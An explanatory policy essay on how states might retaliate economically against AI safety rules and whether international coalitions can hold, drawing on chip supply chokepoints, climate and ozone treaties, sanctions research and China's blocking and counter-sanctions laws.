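# Economic retaliation against AI safety rules, and whether international coordination can withstand it

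## What does it mean for a state to retaliate against AI safety rules?

Economic retaliation against an AI safety rule is a penalty that one state imposes or threatens because another state, or a firm, adopted or obeyed that rule. An AI safety rule is any legal or agreed limit on developing, deploying or supplying artificial intelligence that is meant to prevent serious harm. The penalty can be a tariff, a competition case, loss of access to a market or a withheld shipment of an essential material. Governments have long used such measures in disputes over trade, sanctions and tax. They matter for AI because most plans for limiting dangerous systems need a coalition of countries to apply the same rule, and the coalition can break up if outsiders penalize its members heavily enough.

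### What there is to attack

A single legislature can set a rule for much of the world if foreign firms want its customers. The European Union's AI Act is the main example. *Article 2* of the Act covers any provider that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and foreign firms whose systems produce output for use in the Union. Lawyers call such a rule extraterritorial. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global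 turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, how many safety incidents they had and what they changed afterwards, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Governments can also agree to control the hardware. In October 2022 and October 2023, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Ansari cites the researcher Haydn Belfield, who sees these controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". Safety was at most part of the motive. Former Biden officials, quoted in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, recalled a fear that China would be first to develop AI that brought major military and economic advantages.

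A coalition can come under strain from its own leading member before any outsider acts. Washington needs its allies because their firms make much of the chipmaking equipment, but it sometimes pressures them. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make the Netherlands and Japan tighten their controls on China or face unilateral US restrictions on their chipmaking equipment. The Dutch trade minister told parliament in November 2026 that the government opposed the bill's reach and would consider countermeasures with the EU if it passed, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state-media article that relays Reuters and Bloomberg.

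The most ambitious form of international coordination would be a treaty limiting development of the most capable AI models. No such treaty exists, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has drafted one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which relies on monitoring chip production. Governments have not gone that far. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Finland and Norway lead an initiative, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety; the EU backs it, while the United States opposes international regulation.

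### Why governments can control chips at all

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, is easier to control than algorithms or datasets because it sits in physical machines, while anyone with a copy of an algorithm or dataset can pass it on at almost no cost. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* gives the standard explanation. Compute is detectable because training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which nobody can buy or run unnoticed. It is excludable because governments can keep chips from particular buyers, and quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and measure their use. Compute governance uses these properties to steer AI development by controlling or monitoring chips, the machines that make them, and data centres.

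Cutting off access to AI chips is easier because few companies supply each stage of their production. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy computation. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced logic chips and does most of the "packaging" that joins them to memory. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. For chipmaking materials, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Japanese firms such as Shin-Etsu and SUMCO in silicon wafers and JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo in light-sensitive chemicals, as well as Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products in high-purity gases. A stage is a chokepoint when it has so few suppliers that whoever controls it can deny others access.

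Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected market shares for the whole chain as of July 2026:

| Stage | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | Nvidia (US) | about 86% |
| Most advanced logic chips | Taiwan, mainly TSMC | 92% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 90% |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 100% together |
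| Rare-earth processing | China | 90% |
| Gallium production | China | 99% |

Akimitsu compares the stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's market share, adds the squares and multiplies the sum by 10,000. TSMC's 90% share of packaging alone contributes 0.9² × 10,000 = 8,100. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The use of frontier models scores only about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, so the bottlenecks are mostly in hardware and minerals.

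Regulators could exploit the concentration of chip manufacturing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every new AI chip from the factory to a controlled facility, with a presumption against transfers to anyone outside the agreement. That is feasible while a handful of factories supply the world, but it may not remain so. The draft treaty's notes acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, and Ansari argues that the window in which concentrated manufacturing makes such controls workable is already narrowing.

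### The same bottlenecks serve a retaliator

A state that wants to punish a safety rule can use its control over global economic networks. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains that networks of money, data and goods tend to develop a few heavily connected hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it against others in two ways. It can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"), or it can cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect").

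Farrell and Newman argue that this power depends on domestic institutions that can give orders to the hub, as well as on geography. They found that these institutions differ between networks. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both spy on other states and exclude them, provided the allies agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could gather information without its allies' consent but had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut off. Chip controls more closely resemble the financial case, since no single government has authority over Nvidia, TSMC and ASML together.

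The market share also has to be very high. Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that controlling a chokepoint takes a near monopoly, not just the lead in a market. China's hold on rare earths and Nvidia's hold on AI chips both meet that standard. Akimitsu's treatment of prices also implies that when an essential input makes up little of a product's cost, a retaliator gains far more by withholding it than by raising its price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the product's cost by about θ%. If gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip, for example, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by 0.1%, which no buyer would notice. But without any gallium, the manufacturer couldn't make the chip at all.

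For years the United States did most of the economic coercion, but Farrell and Newman's 2025 Foreign Affairs article *The Weaponized World Economy* describes the country discovering what it is like to be coerced. In a June 2025 speech quoted by Programmable Mutter, Secretary of State Marco Rubio conceded that potential adversaries, including China, could hold US industrial dependence "over our head". Middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China with real economic or diplomatic weight, also have leverage, because Dutch lithography, Korean memory and Japanese materials are all hard to replace. But the companies that supply them need customers, and some of the largest are in the United States and China, the two countries most able to retaliate.

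### Four tools, and where they land

A blocking statute forbids firms from complying with specified foreign rules, or lets those harmed by compliance sue. The EU adopted one in 1996 against US sanctions that reached European companies trading with Cuba, Iran and Libya. A firm that operates in both jurisdictions must then choose which government's rules to break.

A state can retaliate through antitrust action. Its competition authority could investigate a chip company that stopped serving local customers because of an export control, or treat an agreement among AI developers to slow down as a cartel. Such a case can hurt a foreign firm as long as the firm values its sales in the country bringing it. Akimitsu argues that antitrust cannot reach chokepoints in foreign or state hands, but that is true only when the aim is to break up a monopoly.

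Market exclusion cuts a country or firm off from its customers through tariffs, bans, procurement rules or informal instructions to buyers. The main American instrument is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs and other measures against foreign practices that the US government judges unfair to US commerce. The trade specialist Yan Guangpu, quoted in Feng (2026), *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, observes that the harm often falls on exporters with no connection to the original dispute.

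A supply cutoff withholds an input or service that the target cannot quickly replace. In 2023 China began requiring licences to export two chipmaking metals, gallium and germanium, and a year later it stopped selling them to the United States. Akimitsu notes that gallium then became much more expensive outside China. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that governments can also restrict cloud services, and that firms can decline to serve particular countries.

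Any of these forms of retaliation can target a firm, one member state or the whole coalition, and the likely response differs. A firm has no vote on the rule, but it can lobby against it, leave a market or quietly comply less, so the rule can fail while every government still supports it. When retaliation targets one member, the others may be tempted to stand aside. In June 2026, Feng reports, President Donald Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne over France's 3% tax on digital services. A winegrower's loss in Bordeaux costs the government in Warsaw nothing unless the members have agreed to spread it (loss-sharing). Retaliating against every member at once removes the temptation to stand aside, but the retaliator loses more because it gives up trade with the whole group.

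### Telling retaliation from ordinary policy

States raise tariffs and open competition cases for many reasons, so a hostile measure that follows a safety rule may be unrelated to it. The measure can be called retaliation if the state itself linked it to the rule, the timing fits, and the state eased it when the rule changed. The easing is the strongest evidence of the three because it shows what the state wanted.

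A dispute from July 2026 illustrates the test, though it concerns competition rules rather than AI safety. On 23 July the EU fined Google €890 million under its Digital Markets Act. The next day Trump announced a trade investigation of the EU, complained of fines on American technology companies, and predicted that the penalties "will be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The link and the timing are about as clear as they ever get. The third piece of evidence would be Washington relenting after the EU changed course, and until that happens the case is probable retaliation. Timing alone would mislead, because on the day of the Google fine the White House also announced Section 301 tariffs on more than 60 countries, and its stated complaint there was weak enforcement of bans on goods made with forced labour.

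The test will miss some real cases. A government that gives its instructions informally may leave no stated link to the safety rules, and if a threat works early, there is no measure to examine. For example, Chatham House, a London policy institute, lists fear of a US backlash among the reasons for the EU's shift from safety towards competitiveness, alongside industry pressure and worries about growth. This kind of evidence is much harder to weigh than a tariff schedule.

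Calling a measure retaliation does not settle who is in the wrong, because the retaliating government commonly believes it is the injured party. Section 301 covers "unjustifiable," "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" practices, and Feng reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained that the EU's fines on Google alone exceeded 2% of the EU budget. The EU answers that Google broke a published rule by favouring its own services. Complaints of discrimination will be hard to avoid with AI rules, even carefully neutral ones, because a limit on the largest models falls mainly on the two countries that build them.

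The other common complaint is overreach, and allies make it as readily as rivals. In *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), People's Daily Online describes the MATCH Act as "long-arm jurisdiction", Chinese state media's usual phrase for American extraterritorial rules. The article also quotes the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling the bill "extremely unwise" and "extra-jurisdictional". The EU's AI Act makes this complaint awkward for Europeans, because it also binds firms outside the EU, although only if they do business there or their systems' output is used there.

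### How far other cases carry over

Few states have yet punished anyone specifically over an AI safety rule. Most of the evidence comes from export controls, digital regulation, shipping emissions, tax and trade disputes, and these cases differ from AI safety rules in two ways that limit what we can conclude from them.

One difference is the speed of AI development. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold during a three-year trade dispute, which is not a long one. A retaliator in a tax dispute usually has to get the tax withdrawn, but delaying an AI rule might be enough, because the systems it was written for would be obsolete by the time it took effect. Coalitions cannot easily speed up, either. Ansari cites an estimate that limits and meters built into chips would take 18 months to four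 years to develop, then four more years to spread widely enough.

The other difference is that the countries most likely to retaliate are also the leading AI developers. Of the 164 frontier models from 2025 in Akimitsu's sample, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68, about nine in ten between them. A coalition without either country would directly restrain very few developers and would have to rely on its markets and the chokepoints it controls. Chatham House argues that the US has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential models. Both countries see a possible strategic advantage in getting ahead, so they may accept losses over AI that no government would accept over a shipping levy. They also supply the technology that coalition members want to regulate. Canada has committed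 $2 billion to its own AI infrastructure, but American cloud companies subject to US law operate key facilities, as Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* notes.

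## Why do some coalitions hold when their members are punished?

A government that comes under economic pressure over an AI safety rule has to decide whether belonging to the coalition is still worth it. It will stay if

*g* + *x* > *c* + *p*

Here *g* is what the country gains from its own participation, *x* is what it would lose by leaving, *c* is its cost of complying with the rule, and *p* is its share of the punishment.

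The gain *g* is often small because it excludes the benefit of other members' restraint, which a country keeps even if it leaves the coalition. This is why free-riding (enjoying a common benefit without contributing to it) is tempting. Climate change is an extreme case. According to *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015), if a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, only about $4 of that falls on the United States. An American government that cared only about its own country would therefore pay no more than about $4 to prevent a tonne of emissions. AI safety rules are probably a mixed case. A rule that keeps unsafe products off the home market mainly protects the country that adopts it, but a lower risk of worldwide catastrophe benefits members and outsiders alike.

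### A worked example

In a hypothetical coalition of ten equal members, each gains 3 from its own participation and loses 2 by complying. There is no penalty for leaving, so staying is worth 1 to each member. A retaliator can inflict a total loss of 8. If it spreads the loss evenly, each member loses 0.8 but still gains 0.2 by staying, so all ten stay. If it aims all 8 at one member, that member would lose 7 overall by staying, so it leaves. The retaliator can then make the same threat to the next member.

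If the members share the loss equally, each of *k* members loses 8/*k*. The coalition holds while that is less than 1, the value of staying, so it needs at least nine members. If leaving also means losing access to something worth 4, such as the other members' markets or chips, staying is worth 5 and two members are enough.

| Where the loss of 8 falls | Value of staying, before punishment | Loss to each country that bears it | Result |
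|---|---|---|---|
| On all ten equally | 1 | 0.8 | All stay |
| On one member | 1 | 8 | That member leaves |
| On one, shared by nine | 1 | 0.89 | All nine stay |
| On one, shared by eight | 1 | 1 | No reason to stay |
| On one, shared by two, if leaving forfeits 4 | 5 | 4 | Both stay |

A retaliator that can choose will therefore pressure members one at a time. This can break up the coalition even though its ten members together gain 10 from staying and the retaliator can take away only 8.

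Loss-sharing helps, but it leaves little margin in the example. If one member leaves, the remaining nine can still bear the loss. If a second leaves, each remaining share rises to exactly 1, which cancels the gain, and any further departure makes staying a net loss. A government that merely suspects two others of wavering therefore has a reason to leave first, so a coalition can collapse in a cascade even though most of its members would have preferred to keep it.

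Members also have a reason to let others pay. With ten in the scheme, each owes 0.8. If one member does not pay, the other nine can still cover the loss, and that member keeps its 0.8. Every member can reason this way, so voluntary compensation is likely to fall short. The target may expect this shortfall and give in before anyone has paid.

When a threat works, the retaliator loses almost nothing, because it never has to impose the tariff or stop the shipment, and it can use the same threat again. If the target refuses to give in, the retaliator must either sacrifice some of its own trade or back down and make its next threat less believable. Proposals for joint defence, such as the political scientist Victor Cha's "collective resilience", try to make targets more likely to refuse.

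In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) describes a threat that cost very little. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, which World Trade Organization (WTO) panels found illegal. The EU planned to respond in December 2003, less than a year before a presidential election, with tariffs on politically sensitive American products, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start, and the EU never had to impose them. Barrett adds that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, so a member facing a severe threat should ask what carrying it out would cost the country making it.

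The example makes small coalitions look stronger than they are, because it fixes the value of access at 4 however many members remain. In practice, two countries can withhold much less from a deserter than ten can. A coalition that relies on access therefore needs to be large or to control something that nobody can get elsewhere.

### Joining only when enough others do

No third party can enforce a treaty between sovereign states. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore concluded that an agreement must be self-enforcing, meaning that each member finds it worthwhile to join and comply given what the others do. Free-riding makes that hard when many countries are involved, and both models in his article implied that such agreements achieve little.

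The simplest remedy is an activation threshold, which brings the agreement into force only once enough states have joined, so that no state bears the costs alone. In the worked example with loss-sharing, a threshold of nine would mean that the rule bound countries only when their coalition was large enough to protect them. At least one proposed AI agreement includes an activation threshold.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited industrialised countries' greenhouse-gas emissions, set limits that became binding only after a substantial number of countries had ratified it. Barrett finds that this threshold did little to change anyone's behaviour. The United States stayed out. Canada and Japan feared that industry would move to countries without limits, and they insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and other sinks before they would ratify. Kyoto did come into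 force, but it required less of them as a result. A threshold may even encourage this kind of bargaining, because it gives leverage to countries whose ratification is still needed.

Governments have also made conditional offers outside treaties, with no more success. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax on condition that other rich countries adopted it too. The others refused, and the Community dropped the proposal. Before Kyoto, the Europeans offered to cut emissions by 15% if other rich countries did the same, but settled for 8%.

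A threshold protects countries only when they join. It adds nothing to *x*, so a member that comes under pressure a year later can leave as easily as if there were no threshold. Kyoto's penalty for members that broke their limits was nearly useless. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it also had to consent to its next limit, and it could hold out for one generous enough to absorb the penalty. Canada ratified the treaty, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target.

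### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is Barrett's example of a treaty that worked. Almost every country has joined, and compliance is nearly perfect. By 1998 its members had adjusted and amended it seven times, and it was clear that the ozone layer would be protected.

Much of the treaty's strength came from its ban on trade between members and non-members in ozone-depleting substances and products that contain them. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, and its loss would grow with every country that joined. In the terms used above, the ban made *x* large. The negotiators had also planned to ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, until experts advised that this was not feasible.

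Members never had to use the ban against anyone, because outsiders believed that they would. If production had moved abroad, members would have paid for the phase-out and still lost much of the benefit, so cutting off trade was in their own interest. By contrast, governments impose most sanctions reluctantly and are glad to drop them. Kyoto's members, for example, could suspend a country that exceeded its emissions limit from trading permits. But suspending a large seller would have raised the price for every country that needed to buy, and suspending a large buyer would have hurt the sellers.

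The treaty also paid poorer countries to join. Since 1990 rich members have covered the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, dividing the bill according to the United Nations scale of contributions. They had paid more than $2.5 billion by 2009, according to Barrett's pamphlet for the British think tank Policy Exchange (2009). He considers the combination of payments and a trade ban essential. The payments meant that developing countries that joined were no worse off than they would have been without the treaty, while the trade ban made them worse off if they stayed out. If the coalition had threatened poor countries without paying them, it would have had a much weaker claim to be acting fairly.

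Advanced AI chips resemble ozone-depleting chemicals in some ways that would help a trade ban work. They are physical goods that cross borders, a few firms make them, and members of a compute agreement would want to keep them from outsiders anyway. Barrett recommends narrow agreements because a trade ban is effective only where there is trade to stop. One of his candidates is aluminium, where twelve countries accounted for 82% of world production. Advanced chipmaking is far more concentrated. A ban on chip sales to non-members would fit an agreement about chips better than one about how developers test their models.

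Ozone was an unusually easy problem, though, as Barrett himself stresses. Its depletion threatened every country, mainly through skin cancer, and substitutes for the chemicals responsible were fairly cheap. The companies that made the old chemicals were also the best placed to make the new ones, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. A developer that wants to train a larger model has no such substitute. The Montreal Protocol also didn't have to survive a great power punishing countries for joining, which an AI coalition has to plan for.

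### Climate clubs

Nordhaus generalised the idea of penalising outsiders, starting from what he calls the "small coalition paradox". In a simple model with ten identical countries and no penalties, the only stable groups are pairs, and the average carbon price is a fifth of the efficient level. Larger groups are unstable because each new member raises the price the group ought to charge, widening the gap between that price and the one each member would choose alone.

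His remedy is a climate club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon went into a product, since its purpose is to make staying out expensive. It should be easier to sustain than most sanctions, because a small tariff usually benefits the country that charges it.

Nordhaus tested the idea on a model of the world economy with 15 regions. He modeled 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from 0% to 10%, and for each one looked for a coalition that no group of regions would want to leave or join. Without a tariff, no region took part. At a carbon price of $12.50 or $25 a tonne, every region joined if the tariff was at least 2%. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gains, but at $100 some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff.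 When he started the model from Kyoto's original members with no penalties, the coalition collapsed every time.

His example of the American decision assumes that the carbon price is $25 and all the other high-income countries have joined. Joining would cost the United States an extra $11.6 billion a year in emission cuts and spare it an extra $3.4 billion in climate damage, so without a tariff it would be $8.2 billion better off outside. With a 4% tariff, staying out would cost it $15.6 billion a year in trade, while joining would gain it $36.7 billion because it could charge the tariff to the countries still outside. With these trade effects included, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off joining.

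The failure at $100 is the most useful result for AI. A stricter rule costs members more, but the tariff on outsiders stays the same. Some regions therefore prefer to pay the tariff, which shrinks the club and leaves it with less trade to withhold. Modest obligations on AI, such as reporting serious incidents, might survive with weak penalties for leaving, but a halt to frontier development would need very strong penalties, particularly for governments that expect a strategic advantage from continuing.

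Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, so his figures don't measure how a club would fare if they did. He wants trade law amended to authorise the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. If outsiders did retaliate, their counter-tariffs would reduce members' gains from trade and add a cost that his model sets at zero. Some countries that stay in the club in his model would presumably leave. The club could raise its tariff to keep them, but that would give outsiders a stronger motive to retaliate. Barrett warns that blunt trade restrictions in support of an agreement that others consider unfair may only start a trade war. A club would be most exposed at the beginning, when it is small and most of the world economy is outside it. An AI coalition without the United States and China would be in that position for as long as they stayed out.

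A club might face less retaliation if it asked less of its outer members. Iverson (2024) modelled a two-tier climate club in which countries in the outer tier avoid the club's tariff by charging a fixed fraction of the inner tier's carbon price. The club cut emissions four and a half times as much as countries acting separately would, but only a third as much as would be efficient. Its stable inner tier consisted of the United States and the EU, so the model offers little support for an AI coalition without the United States.

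Nordhaus is also wary of payments between members, which loss-sharing would require. Suppose three countries have a surplus of 300 to divide by majority vote. They might start with 100 each, but two of them can then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can make one of them a better offer, and no division is ever stable. He calls this the "stab-in-the-back syndrome" and rules out side payments in his model. The Montreal Protocol suggests that payments can work if a formula fixes them in advance. A coalition that waits until a member is under attack to discuss who should compensate it will face this bargaining problem when disagreement is most damaging.

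### Evidence from coalitions that impose sanctions

Economic sanctions provide a larger set of cases. Countries that jointly sanction another country give up trade with it, and each could profit by quietly resuming that trade, so they face much the same temptation as members of a safety coalition. The comparison is imperfect because sanctioning countries choose their own losses, whereas a country retaliating against a safety coalition chooses which members to hurt.

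*Coercive cooperation* (Martin 1992) examines 99 cases of sanctions since 1945 and studies four episodes closely, including British sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands War. Usually one country leads and the others are tempted to free-ride. The leader wins them over with threats or side payments, which work only if the others believe it will follow through. Martin's article *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (1993) found that cooperation was higher when sanctions were costly. Her explanation is that a leader that has accepted heavy losses, or committed itself through an international institution, would be embarrassed to back out.

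The article acknowledges that the evidence may be biased, because sanctions may never begin if no country takes the lead, and such cases are missing from the data. That is worrying for middle powers, since a coalition without the United States or China would have no obvious leader, except perhaps the EU. The coalition's leading members would have to show early that they were willing to lose money over the rule.

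In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner (2000) asked why sanctions with broad support seemed to work no better than sanctions by a single country. He found a good deal of evidence that large coalitions reach agreement and then fail to keep it. He found little evidence for another explanation, that they bargain badly, for instance because they unite around a principle and then cannot compromise.

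The American grain embargo of 1980 is his main example. President Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan, and eight days later Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to take advantage of the restrictions. Within days the Soviets offered Argentina 25% above the market price. Argentina pulled out, and in April it signed a five-year supply deal. Australia and then Canada increased their own sales, and that year the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain. President Ronald Reagan ended the embargo three months after taking office. The Soviets used a reward where a retaliator would use a punishment, but as in the worked example, they made leaving attractive to one member, and its departure weakened the others' reason to stay.

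Drezner then tested the idea on 110 cases between 1914 and 1990. When no international organisation backed the sanctions, more cooperation among the countries imposing them went with smaller concessions from the target (a coefficient of −0.594 for each step on a four-step scale of cooperation). When an organisation did back them, more cooperation went with larger concessions (−0.594 + 0.915 = +0.321). Smuggling does not seem to explain the difference, because sanctions by the broadest coalitions cost the target nearly as much without an organisation's backing (3.27% of national income) as with it (3.73%). Drezner thinks targets of coalitions without this backing held out because they expected the coalition to break up.

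Organisations reassured each government that the others were holding firm, helped leaders resist pressure at home, and channelled payments to the countries losing the most, such as Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. They rarely kept members in line by punishing them. A government that deserted would also damage an organisation it valued for other reasons, which raises *x* without any new penalty. During the North Korean nuclear dispute of 1993–94, Japan was reluctant to impose sanctions without United Nations backing, partly because Japanese political parties had embarrassing financial links to a pro-North Korean association. A UN decision would have made those objections at home easier to override.

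This is good but inconclusive evidence that institutions matter. Only 24 of the episodes had an organisation's support, and with a different measure of success the benefit of that support narrowly missed statistical significance. Organisations may also prefer to back coalitions that are already strong. Drezner measured what the target conceded, so the link to whether coalitions survived is partly an inference. The grain embargo makes that inference plausible, as does the incentive a retaliator shares with a sanctioned country to wait if it thinks the opposing coalition will break up.

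The kind of organisation may also matter. Bryan Early and Robert Spice built on Drezner's theory and argued that small bodies such as the EU should be much better than the United Nations at securing their members' cooperation, as Early explained in Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success* (2014). For AI, that favours starting with an existing group whose members depend on one another. However, a small group has fewer countries to share the loss when a retaliator targets one of them.

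## Can a blocking statute stop firms from obeying another country's rules?

Firms have to carry out the rules that a coalition of governments agrees on, so a state that dislikes a rule can forbid firms to obey it instead of pressuring the governments. European governments issued such orders in 1982, when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The EU and China now have permanent blocking statutes.

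### The choice facing a firm

China drew on the EU's statute when it wrote its Blocking Rules in 2021. Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026) divides the Chinese procedure into five steps:

1. A Chinese company tells the Ministry of Commerce, within 30 days, that a foreign law or measure is keeping it from normal business with a third country.
2. A group of ministries assesses whether the measure is an unjustified extraterritorial rule.
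3. If it is, the Commerce Ministry may issue a prohibition order, and nobody in China may then recognise, enforce or observe the measure.
4. A company that cannot safely disobey the foreign measure may ask for an exemption. The ministry should normally decide within 30 days.
5. A Chinese company that loses money because someone else obeyed the blocked measure can sue for compensation in a Chinese court.

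Suppose the US Treasury blacklists a Chinese refinery that has an account at the Shanghai branch of an American bank, and China responds with a prohibition order. If the bank refuses the refinery's payments, it breaks the Chinese order and the refinery can sue. If it processes them, it breaks US sanctions. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026) points out that a company in this position can ask China for an exemption or the US Treasury for a licence. If both refuse, it has to decide which law to break.

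A firm that cares only about money will obey the foreign rule if

*q*<sub>F</sub>*F* > *q*<sub>B</sub>*B* + *V*

Here *F* is what the firm would lose if the foreign government punished it, and *q*<sub>F</sub> is the chance of that punishment. *B* and *q*<sub>B</sub> are the loss and the chance of punishment under the blocking statute, and *V* is the profit from the business that the foreign rule forbids. Suppose that business is worth €50 million and continuing it carries a 10% chance of losing €5 billion, for an expected loss of €500 million. If a blocking statute guarantees a €500,000 fine for stopping, the right-hand side rises from €50 million to €50.5 million, so the firm still stops. The expected penalty under the statute would have to exceed €450 million for the firm to continue. Exemptions also weaken the statute, because a firm that has one can obey the foreign rule without penalty.

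### China's laws from 2020 to 2026

China built its framework in layers, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) sets out:

| Instrument | Issuer | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List (2020) | Ministry of Commerce | Trade, investment and entry limits on foreign firms that cut off or discriminate against Chinese ones |
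| Blocking Rules (January 2021) | Ministry of Commerce | Orders against obeying foreign measures that restrict Chinese trade with third countries |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (June 2021) | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Countermeasures against those behind discriminatory measures, and lawsuits by the Chinese parties harmed |
| Decree 834 (April 2026) | State Council | Supply-chain investigations and countermeasures, and action against unlawful information gathering |
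| Decree 835 (April 2026) | State Council | Orders against any "improper" extraterritorial measure, and a "malicious entity list" |

The 2021 Blocking Rules cover foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from trading with a third country, such as Iran, but not restrictions on trade between China and the country imposing them, such as an American ban on selling chips to China. Decree 835 is much broader. The Ministry of Justice can designate any foreign measure as improper after considering whether it violates international law or harms Chinese interests, how closely the conduct is connected to the foreign state, and "other relevant factors". Nobody may then carry out the measure or help to do so. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) reads the ban as covering foreigners too, although only Chinese persons and entities, including foreign companies' Chinese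 subsidiaries, can apply for a waiver.

Decree 835 also increases the penalties for disobeying. Under the older rules, the Commerce Ministry could issue warnings, correction orders and fines of unspecified size. Now a firm that violates a prohibition order may lose access to government contracts, foreign trade and cross-border data transfers. Foreigners who "promote or participate in" an improper measure can go on the malicious entity list, which allows China to freeze their assets, refuse them visas and ban others from dealing with them. These penalties can extend to organisations they control. Debevoise notes that "promote" does not appear in the 2021 sanctions law and suggests it could cover people who lobby for a foreign measure.

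Firms also risk private lawsuits, which do not depend on officials deciding to act. *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* (Yu, Jiang and Jia, 2026) reports a Nanjing case in which a Chinese company recovered more than 80 million yuan from a foreign business partner that had suspended payments because of a third country's sanctions. In early 2026 Haiyue Energy, a state-controlled company, sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two US banks for about $40 million because the banks had never completed its payments to a Hong Kong oil trader that Washington later sanctioned. The cases against the banks are pending, according to Morrison Foerster. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) considers it an open question under Decree 835 whether a Chinese court can hear such a claim against a defendant with no presence in China.

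Decree 834 matters for any AI safety rule that requires firms to trace chips, because its Article 13 lets the authorities act against anyone who investigates supply chains in China in violation of Chinese law. Yu and colleagues call this an explicit ban on unauthorised audits, but Steptoe, another law firm, argues that the article creates no new prohibition and only refers to existing data and security laws. Steptoe's reading fits the wording better, but China has other ways to punish auditors. On 5 August 2026 it put six US organisations on its countermeasure list and barred everyone in China from dealing with them. One was the Responsible Business Alliance, whose supply-chain audits many multinationals use, as Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China's Countermeasure List* (2026) explains.

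*How China is reinforcing its 'legal shield' against foreign pressure*, by Liang, reports that the European Chamber of Commerce in China criticised Decree 835 for its "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion", which the chamber said went far beyond similar Western laws. The chamber is right that the decree is vague, since a firm cannot tell in advance which foreign rules the ministry will find improper. Its comparison is also fair. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"* (2026) describes the EU statute as largely defensive, while China's decree adds powers to punish foreigners. Most foreign firms have so far had little contact with those powers. Although China made 67 additions to its Unreliable Entity List in 2025, up from three in 2024, Jones Day finds that enforcement has mainly hit US defence companies.

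### The first blocking order

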